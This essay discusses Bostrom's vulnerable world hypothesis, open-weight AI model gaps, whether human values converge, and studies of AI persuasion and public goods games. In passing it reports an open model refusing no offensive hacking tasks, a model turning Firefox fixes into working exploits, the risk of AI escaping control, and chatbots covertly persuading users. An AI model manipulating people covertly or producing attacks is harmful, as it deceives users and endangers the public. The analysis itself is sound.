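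Type-2b vulnerabilities arise when a great many people each do a little damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent, and a large increase in altruism doubles it to 2 percent. For somebody who earns $20,000 a year, the tempting amount rises from $200 to $400. The new altruism prevents disaster only if the action saves between $200 and $400, because people would already have passed up a smaller saving and would still take a larger one.

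Bostrom concedes that the 1 percent figure may be too low. It fits how little most people give to global charities, but people may accept a larger loss to avoid causing harm than to do good. In any case, nearly half the world could carry on as before without causing this kind of catastrophe. A tax could also reduce the need for altruism. If a government charged $400 for the action that saves $500, the remaining $100 gain would be too little to tempt most people, even if nobody became more altruistic. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) raises the possibility of a similar "AI danger tax" because he thinks it unwise to leave collective safety to altruism alone.

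Bostrom adds a Type-0 for bad luck, when people develop a technology whose hidden dangers nobody has noticed. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one isotope of lithium. If scientists had been similarly wrong in concluding that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, everyone would have died. In a Type-0 case, the key actors would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, so agreement offers no protection unless they also agree to check more carefully.

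### Policing the remainder

Bostrom doesn't expect anyone to reform the last members of the residual, so he considers how states might stop them. The most extreme method he describes is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. He gave the tag its Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments might use it.

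The system would need the agreement of about 200 governments rather than eight billion people. The members of the residual wouldn't have to agree to anything, but every government would have to run the system or something equally reliable, because a single state that refused could shelter somebody who was preparing a pandemic. Bostrom says that such a state would be dangerous even if it refused out of admirable respect for its citizens' privacy. He therefore adds a need for strong global governance, which could make reluctant states comply. His hypothesis also allows for one dominant superpower to impose the system on everyone else, in which case only one government would have to agree.

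Bostrom doesn't recommend global surveillance or world government on balance. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But waiting is also risky, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days and a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. If the system were built early and left switched off, a later tyrant could turn it on.

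Nielsen wonders whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty and still catches preparations for mass destruction. He notes that most existing systems have little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives, so there may be easy improvements. He wants such surveillance because methods for making AI provably safe help only if AI developers choose to use them, and surveillance could also find the developers who don't. But he hasn't designed such a system, and the hard part is keeping it harmless after someone else takes control of it.

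### Which case AI resembles

Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a possible Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody who would take greater risks. Training the most capable models takes so many chips and so much money that only a few companies can do it, and a few governments could stop them. If that stays true, only a small group of people would have to hold back.

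Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that it will. Their makers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long before 3 December 2026 a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open ones. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The delay is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

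Other estimates vary more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two slightly older open models trailed by 4 to 7 months on the institute's tests, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, which may mean that developers of open models tune them to tests they can see. By Raschka's measure, the gap has widened as well as narrowed. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the strongest AI is probably larger than any of these figures.

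A few months is still not long, and the makers of an open model cannot recall it or make its users keep the safeguards. When the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. By June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, apparently no longer believed that anyone could keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users, according to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

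Publishing a model doesn't immediately let everyone run it, though. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an earlier model, Kimi K3, whose files take up about 1.56 terabytes and whose recommended setup needs 64 or more specialized chips. Most people who download it can't run it. They could rent the hardware, but the company renting it out might then notice what they are doing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, reports that models that fit on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. If these patterns hold, a dangerous ability could reach anyone with a small data centre within months, and anyone with a good home computer about a year after it first appeared.

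Being able to cause harm is also very different from being able to devastate civilization. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 work from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. That makes serious hacking possible for many more people, but it is far less destructive than killing 15 percent of humanity. Weapons that could do that usually require physical work as well. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports the counterargument that biological and nuclear weapons face much higher practical barriers than attacks on software.

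So AI does not yet look like a Type-1 vulnerability, and it may never become one. At the frontier it looks like Type-2a, but anything developers learn to build there may soon be available to far more people. Whether it spreads depends on the companies that publish weights, which are also few. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* counted six major labs in three countries with competitive open-weight models, including Google, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. Even with Moonshot and Amazon added, the group is tiny compared with the 8,000 people in Bostrom's residual. An agreement that covered closed developers but left out Moonshot might gain about three months. One that also covered the publishers of open models could last much longer, and would still need the consent of only a few companies and the governments over them.

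But new companies could join that group. Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources", according to the newsletter Interconnects. AI Central notes that GLM-5's developers trained it without any chips from Nvidia, the main American supplier, so withholding American chips won't necessarily keep a newcomer out. If dangerous AI became easy to build, the apocalyptic residual would understate the problem, because an AI that escapes control can do harm that nobody intended. If one person in a thousand would run such a system out of curiosity or ambition, that's eight million people, a thousand times the number who would run it to destroy the world.

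### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

Economists can describe these differences without assuming that anyone intends harm. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in how individual contributions combine, and Scott Barrett later applied the idea to global problems.

With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer's example is a low-lying island where each landholder maintains one stretch of the sea wall, so the water comes in wherever the wall is lowest. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good because one country with the disease could reinfect the others. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. A single country that deflected an asteroid would save everyone, including countries that had refused to help. With an aggregate-effort good, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions,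 the total counts, so extra effort by some can make up for a lack of effort by others.

AI safety includes all three kinds of good. Refraining from building an AI that could kill billions is a weakest-link good among those able to build it. Discovering a reliable method of AI alignment is closer to a best-shot good, because one laboratory could find it and publish it for everybody. But using the method is a weakest-link good if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. Limiting AI-generated misinformation depends mostly on the sum of everyone's efforts. The Firefox attacks show how the kinds can combine, since one team can write a security fix for the whole world, but the fix protects only the people who have received it.

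Requiring all humans to agree makes most sense for weakest-link goods such as the sea wall. Even there, people may not need much persuading, because a landholder who neglects the wall floods his own fields too. If his neighbours keep up their stretches, he is usually better off keeping up his. In this kind of assurance game, people can want the wall for entirely selfish reasons. If somebody is too poor to maintain a stretch, the neighbours can do it for him, much as richer countries can pay for vaccination in poorer ones. The sea wall is a worse model for AI if a developer expects a large private gain from breaking an agreement, and it fails completely if somebody wants a catastrophe.

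### Doubts about the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson isn't convinced that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend, whether for guns, germs, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by theoretical lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 rifle about level with nuclear weapons. Sandberg added that heavier weapons need big support teams, and reported no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

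Needing a team makes mass murder harder, because the people an aspiring murderer tries to recruit will probably refuse or call the police. AI could weaken this protection if software agents can do the team's work. That is a specific reason to think the future may differ from Hanson's missing data series, but so far it rests on an argument about capabilities rather than on recorded deaths.

Past trends may also be little help in predicting a sudden discovery. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there. Then the inhabitants learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, and one of them sets the whole surface alight. Data on fire damage would have shown nothing until that day. Nielsen admits that he hasn't done the detailed calculations, and that nobody can test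 the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way.

Hanson also worries that reasoning from extreme, unlikely scenarios makes bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. It is as easy to invent a story in which surveillance leads to a permanent tyranny as one in which the world ends for lack of surveillance. Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the downsides of stronger governance, on the grounds that people already know them well. Hanson replies that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits should also look for unfamiliar harms. The objection is fair, but it counts mainly against the policing and governance that Bostrom explores. It doesn't affect his argument that reforming most of the residual would achieve little if a Type-1 technology appeared.

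The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, challenges that argument by denying that the residual is a fixed group. People join it for reasons researchers can study and governments can perhaps remove, and he suggests that totalitarianism is an important one. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he's right, Bostrom's surveillance could produce more of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković recommends deradicalization, which he thinks would give humanity more time even if it never eliminated the residual.

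His main example is fictional, so the size of the effect is unknown. The table above also weakens both halves of his case. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5 to 7.5 percentage points, doubling it through oppressive surveillance raises the risk by no more than that. Both changes matter more if attacks are difficult or attackers have to work together, and Ćirković suspects that even Type-1 attacks need a minimum number of people to cooperate.

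He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the technology tree in a strategy game, so that people can see which branches lead to a black ball before they reach it. Such a map would be extremely hard to draw, and Ćirković concedes that it could not guarantee safety. But if a warning came while only a few laboratories could take the next step, people would need to persuade only those laboratories and whoever funds or governs them.

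## How far human values agree, and whether they could be made to converge

Even if only a few companies and governments have to hold back, the people who run them come from societies that disagree about much. An appeal to shared values can work only to the extent that people already share those values or could come to share them. Surveys are the best evidence of what people share now, though they mostly record views on matters such as divorce and obedience rather than how people rank their ultimate values.

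### What surveys find

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981, and scheduled its eighth round for 2024 to 2026. The first seven rounds reached about 450,000 people in 105 countries. Researchers often plot the results on a map with two axes. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. A country's position depends on ten indicators, including trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable.

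Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries' values are drifting apart. They used the 76 countries that had taken part in more than one round and the 40 questions about values asked in every round. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the national averages, which rises as countries diverge.

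The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The average increase was small, about 0.004 per round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period, but the spread grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 percent on euthanasia. When the survey was first conducted in Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest data, the figures are 18 percent for Australia and 49 percent for Pakistan.

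Societies can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. GDP per person had roughly doubled in both, which counts against the old hope that people everywhere will adopt the same liberal values once they are rich enough.

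The divergence seems to have slowed, however. In 33 countries with data for three decades, national values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighbouring countries have also grown more alike in their values. Countries whose own citizens agree most tend to differ most from the rest of the world, so building agreement within each country may not bring humanity closer to shared values. That is only a correlation, and Jackson and Medvedev accept that a different set of questions might have given different results.

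In a newer survey, the level of agreement depended heavily on the question. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on interviews with more than 30,000 people in 25 countries in 2025. At least half of adults in every country said that it is morally unacceptable for married people to have an affair. The share who said the same of homosexuality ranged from 5 percent in Germany and Sweden to 96 percent in Nigeria. In half of the 22 countries that Pew had also surveyed in 2013, people had become less likely to condemn divorce. The share who condemned it fell from 59 to 30 percent in Kenya but rose from 53 to 65 percent in India.

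For AI safety, how much people care about foreigners probably matters more than what they think of divorce. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, measured something close to this with about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Each respondent imagined dividing the local equivalent of $1,000 between two people who were equally well off. One was, for example, a relative, a neighbour or somebody of the same religion, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In another question, they divided the money between a compatriot and somebody from anywhere in the world.

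About 26 percent of respondents always split the money equally, while 17 percent gave the stranger a fifth of it or less. The stranger's average share ranged from around 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia, and was slightly lower in richer countries. *Moral Universalism* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, attributed almost all of this variation to different moral views about how to treat different relationships. But the money was imaginary and respondents could not keep any of it, so the answers show what people think is fair, not what they would give up for a stranger.

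The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in Nature in 2018, looked at how people rank things that most of them value. Website visitors from 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. The strongest preferences overall were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. People in a group of mostly Asian countries favoured the young much less than people elsewhere did. The visitors had chosen to take part and were disproportionately young men, so the study can't give reliable national averages. It still illustrates how people can care about the same things but lack value alignment in the strict sense, because they weigh those things differently.

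### Disagreements about facts

Some of this disagreement may not be about values at all. Two people can disagree about legalising euthanasia simply because they expect different consequences, as the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). If one of them fears that relatives will pressure elderly people into dying and the other doesn't, evidence from countries with legal euthanasia might lead them to agree. The same evidence wouldn't persuade somebody who thinks that ending a life is always wrong. A survey that asks only whether euthanasia is justifiable doesn't show whether people disagree about its consequences or about values.

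Disputes over AI policy also mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Suppose that two ministers would both accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 percent in exchange for faster medical progress. One puts the risk from a new model at 0.1 percent and wants to release it, while the other puts it at 10 percent and wants to stop it. Their values on this issue are the same, so better testing could end the dispute. Two other ministers might agree that the risk is 5 percent but disagree about releasing the model, because only one of them thinks cures for millions of patients are worth that risk. Testing can't settle their dispute, because it is about values. David Dalrymple sharply lowered an estimate of the risk of extinction, which could have changed Dalrymple's policy views a great deal without any change in values.

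Recent experiments suggest that evidence can change people's minds even in stubborn factual disputes. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Neither shortening its replies nor warning people that it would try to persuade them clearly made the AI less persuasive. Only telling it to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument did. Under that instruction, 5.7 percent of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5 percent in the standard version.

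So surveys probably overstate how much values differ on some questions. They may understate it on others, because people can give the same answer for incompatible reasons, just as the religious and secular states stopped at the same limit for different reasons.

### The case against expecting convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity probably won't come to share the same values, even in favourable conditions. They ask whether most people with power would correctly understand what makes a future good and be motivated to bring one about, which is a much higher standard than survival. They argue elsewhere that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so two groups that agree on nearly everything could each regard the other's ideal future as a near-total waste.

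People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Some philosophers think a good life consists of pleasure and others think it consists of getting what one wants, but both will recommend staying healthy. The agreement could end once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. A life engineered for the most pleasure might be an unchanging bliss in which a person hardly wants anything, and philosophers who value getting what one wants might think that worse than an ordinary life.

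This part of the argument is less discouraging for AI safety than for the far future, because staying alive is also useful for almost any purpose. Both groups could support banning AI that would kill them and postpone their disagreement about bliss. But the disagreement could start early if they expected the first superintelligence to settle it permanently. A government that thought the winner of the race would impose its values on the whole future would have a reason to race now, even if the difference in values had no practical effect for centuries.

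People also have reasons to conform outwardly. Anyone who voices strange moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate, so public agreement can hide private dissent. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so outward conformity can become sincere agreement after a few generations.

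Moreover, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and values that are close now may move far apart with more of it. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart will be only about 17 centimetres apart after each has walked 10 metres, but about 2.8 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. People who could redesign their own minds, or consult AI advisers with different personalities, might diverge much more.

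The comparison assumes that reflection does not lead people toward any particular values. If there were a moral truth that careful thinkers tend to find, they could start with different values and still converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider both possibilities in a separate argument.

If there is an objective moral truth, it would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. People who learned it might not care, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Or, if believing a moral claim does make people want to act on it, they might avoid learning such an inconvenient truth. If there is no objective truth, different people have no reason to arrive at the same values. Even two people who decided to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently, and human nature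 gives little guidance on that.

The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Nobody knows how strange the moral truth would be, if there is one, and people have sometimes made large sacrifices for moral ideas their grandparents would have found bizarre. But people who reflect in different ways from different starting points could easily reach different conclusions, and something specific would have to bring them together.

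### Why optimists expect more agreement

Optimists suggest several ways human values could converge. One is by correcting mistakes. If most moral disputes rest on false beliefs or faulty reasoning, people who know more and think better should disagree less. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI could clear up many such mistakes, but they argue that people with different starting points and different ways of weighing arguments could still disagree when no mistakes are left. Neither side knows how much of today's disagreement would remain, because no one has yet corrected the mistakes behind it.

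Values might also converge through whatever has caused moral progress so far. Most societies have abandoned slavery, and even dictatorships now tend to call themselves democracies. If education and experience caused these changes, they may cause more. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. The trend may also have been an accident. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian.

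They also doubt that the process is enough. Oppressed groups won many of their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Developers might one day create digital minds designed never to complain. Progress on these issues would have to come about in some other way.

Moral views may be converging less than Moorhouse and MacAskill grant. They say that these views seem to be broadly converging on liberal democratic values, and cite the World Values Survey for the shift towards secular and self-expressive ones. But Jackson and Medvedev found in the same survey that countries have diverged most in their views on individual freedom. Average support for it rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed fairly stable in Africa and Asia. An optimist can reply that 40 years is a short time and that Africa and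 Asia may follow, as the Kenyan figures on divorce suggest.

Some people now hope that superintelligent AI will do the moral reasoning that people find too hard, since it could examine arguments from more angles than any philosopher and explain its conclusions patiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would ask it to. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that centuries of reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers instead, and still buy the present. A conclusion that took an AI the equivalent of a million years of thought might also be as hard to explain to people as online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest.

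Some also expect abundance to make people more altruistic, because the rich run out of things to buy for themselves. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 percent return would earn them $800 billion a year, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. Future billionaires might prefer to collect galaxies. Still, the two authors don't think the future depends on convergence. They put more hope in bargains between a minority who want to do good and everyone else, as they explain in a summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

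### Education and mediation

People who want more agreement could start with schools rather than wait for reflection to produce it, and some evidence suggests that schools would help. Evans and colleagues found that people with less education were more likely to condemn nearly all of the nine behaviours in the Pew survey. In Mexico, for example, 70 percent of adults without a secondary education disapproved of using marijuana, compared with 39 percent of other adults.

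Education is associated with different attitudes to strangers in different places. Cappelen and colleagues predicted that college graduates and city dwellers would treat strangers more equally. This was true in Western Europe, the United States and Australia, but elsewhere educated city dwellers favoured their own groups more than other people did. If education causes these differences, which neither survey can establish, then sending everybody to university could widen the differences between countries. Education would also take decades to have an effect, because children who start school in 2026 will not be running governments or AI companies until about the middle of the century.

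AI might help adults find common ground sooner. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

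That is useful, but the groups came from one country with one legal system, and endorsing a shared statement may not change what anyone ultimately cares about. Arguing with people directly can have a larger effect on a single topic. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found in an experiment with a representative American sample that conversations with a chatbot reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points. The effect lasted at least a month.

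Both approaches depend on people accepting the AI as fair. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short message that the AI was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. People would probably be more suspicious of an AI that mediated between the United States and China, because one of the two countries might well have built it, and the other country's officials would have good reason to point this out.

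### What AI persuasion can change

AI can now persuade people better than the best human persuaders tested against it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

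Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, champion debaters by 8.3, and the AI by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They did not improve significantly after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

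The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

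In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the non-political chat, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

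To be persuaded, people also have to sit through the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on one economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation.

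Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a forum post from November, concludes that nobody has yet shown AI persuasion working at scale in the real world, though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to it. That could change as people spend more time talking to AI, and an effective covert campaign would be hard to detect.

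An AI can change people's views on a policy without changing their values. If it convinces a tenant that a cap on rents would leave fewer homes to rent, the tenant may turn against the cap but still want an affordable home. Because factual claims were important in these experiments, most of the shift in views more likely came from changes like this than from changes in values. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that human persuaders who relied more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

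The donations are a harder case, because they involved a sacrifice. But most of the participants presumably cared about children already, and the researchers had told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve, so it may have worked like a good charity leaflet, only better. To show that AI can change values, an experiment would have to find that people's priorities had shifted lastingly across many issues, including ones the AI never mentioned.

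Changing beliefs about the facts might be enough for AI safety. If rival leaders already want to survive and disagree only about the danger, an honest adviser with good evidence could achieve much of what a change of values would. But the same methods also work for dishonest advisers. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. By that distinction, a chatbot that hides its aim is manipulating people even if everything it tells them is true.

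It's unclear how much less persuasive an AI would be if it were honest about trying to persuade. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing that an AI intended to persuade reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested. But the warning in the conspiracy experiments made no detectable difference, and the open conversation in the eight-week study had a large effect. Perhaps people discount an announced persuader more on political questions than on factual ones, though the eight-week study doesn't fit that explanation well.

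For values to converge, persuasion would also have to push everyone in the same direction. Rivals with strong AI could each use it to convince their own public that the other side can't be trusted. If one company's AI were persuasive enough to win such contests everywhere, people would converge on whatever that company chose to have it argue for.

### Why uniform values could be dangerous

Force has sometimes changed values where argument did not. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the many countries that abolished slavery under British pressure, religious conversion by conquest, and Germany and Japan's embrace of democratic values after the Second World War. These examples include some of the best changes in history, so coercion can spread good values. But it spreads the values of whoever is strongest, whether or not they are right.

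A shortage of time makes coercion more tempting. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, education will come too late, and the effect of a single conversation will have mostly worn off. A government convinced that humanity must share its values to survive might conclude that it had to impose them, but it could not impose them on a nuclear power without risking another catastrophe. Even softer pressure can backfire. Jackson and Medvedev note that Russia has presented its war in Ukraine as a war against Western values, and that Chinese politicians have attacked countries for forcibly promoting democracy and human rights. They don't know how far such rhetoric causes values to diverge, but the rhetoric suggests that a campaign for global values would meet resistance.

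Even if nobody imposed it, uniformity of values would have a serious drawback, because people who all share a mistaken value have no one to correct them. If humanity had settled on one set of values in 1700, those values would probably have permitted slavery. Abolitionists could argue against slavery because they didn't share the prevailing view, and the societies that abolished it first set an example for others and, in Britain's case, also put pressure on them. Advanced AI could make such a mistake permanent if the people in charge used it to enforce their values or to train their successors.

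Moorhouse and MacAskill think a global dictator would be unlikely to create a nearly ideal future, because a dictator has no special reason to want the moral truth and can ignore anyone who points it out. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought a dictator would have a good chance of creating such a future by working out what was truly valuable and then pursuing it.

People who share a commitment to criticism may disagree about almost everything else. Scientists, for example, agree that ideas should be tested and still argue constantly. Someone who favours common values could reasonably include a love of criticism among them, but this would be agreement about how to handle disagreement. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about reflection, people who sincerely valued criticism would not keep the same ultimate values for long.

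However, diversity of values is dangerous when a single mistake is enough to cause disaster. Suppose the world consists of five blocs, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of making some moral or practical error. If the error is to tolerate something like slavery, the chance that all five make it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, so at least one bloc will almost certainly object. If the blocs had uniform values and erred together, that chance would be 20 percent. But if the error is to believe that a deadly AI is safe to switch on, one mistaken bloc can kill everyone. The chance that at least one of the five makes this error is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent if they all think alike.

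Real blocs copy one another's ideas, so their errors are not independent and both contrasts are smaller than this. The second contrast also depends on each bloc being free to act on its own judgement. If all five had to approve before anyone switched on such an AI, the deadly mistake would happen only if all five were wrong, which would be less likely if they thought differently from one another.

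## What people will give up for a common good

Even people who share a value may refuse to give anything up for it. The argument that survival requires a shared goal also includes a call for sacrifice, which here means giving something up now and getting nothing in return. Saving for a pension is an investment rather than a sacrifice, because the saver expects the money back. Fire insurance isn't a sacrifice either, because all buyers are protected against a loss of their own, even though most never make a claim.

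Contributing on condition that others do can be an investment or a sacrifice, depending on the situation. In a stag hunt it is an investment that depends on trust, because a hunter who joins the others expects a share of the stag, which is worth more than the hare he could catch alone. In a prisoner's dilemma it is a sacrifice, because a party would gain more by racing while its rival holds back than by holding back too.

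Paying to prevent a catastrophe can look like insurance to a country but like an almost pure sacrifice to a single citizen. One citizen's payment barely changes the risk, and that citizen would be protected even without paying.

### Giving when others give

Economists study this problem with public goods games. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students at the University of Zurich play one in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so giving one cost the giver 0.6 tokens and earned the other three a total of 1.2. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But a player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything ended up with 44.

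The students each filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table determined a real payment, so claiming to be more generous than they were could cost them money. They played only once, so nobody could profit later from a good reputation.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. About 30 percent of the students gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Another 14 percent raised their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, then cut them. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found similar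 results. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but hardly anyone gave a substantial amount regardless of what the others gave.

This mixture of people helps explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly. Suppose 30 percent of players never give anything and the other 70 percent give exactly the previous round's average. An average of 10 tokens would fall to 7 in the next round and to 1.7 after five rounds, even though most players are willing to match what others give. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline among real players mainly to their wish to give a little less than others, rather than to changes in what they expect others to give.

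Cooperation does not decline in every group. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes games with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, where groups settled into lasting patterns of either high or low cooperation. It also cites earlier evidence that homogeneous communities often provide public goods better than divided ones. That evidence gives some support to the case for shared values, though another reason may be that neighbours in close-knit communities find it easier to watch one another and shame those who don't contribute.

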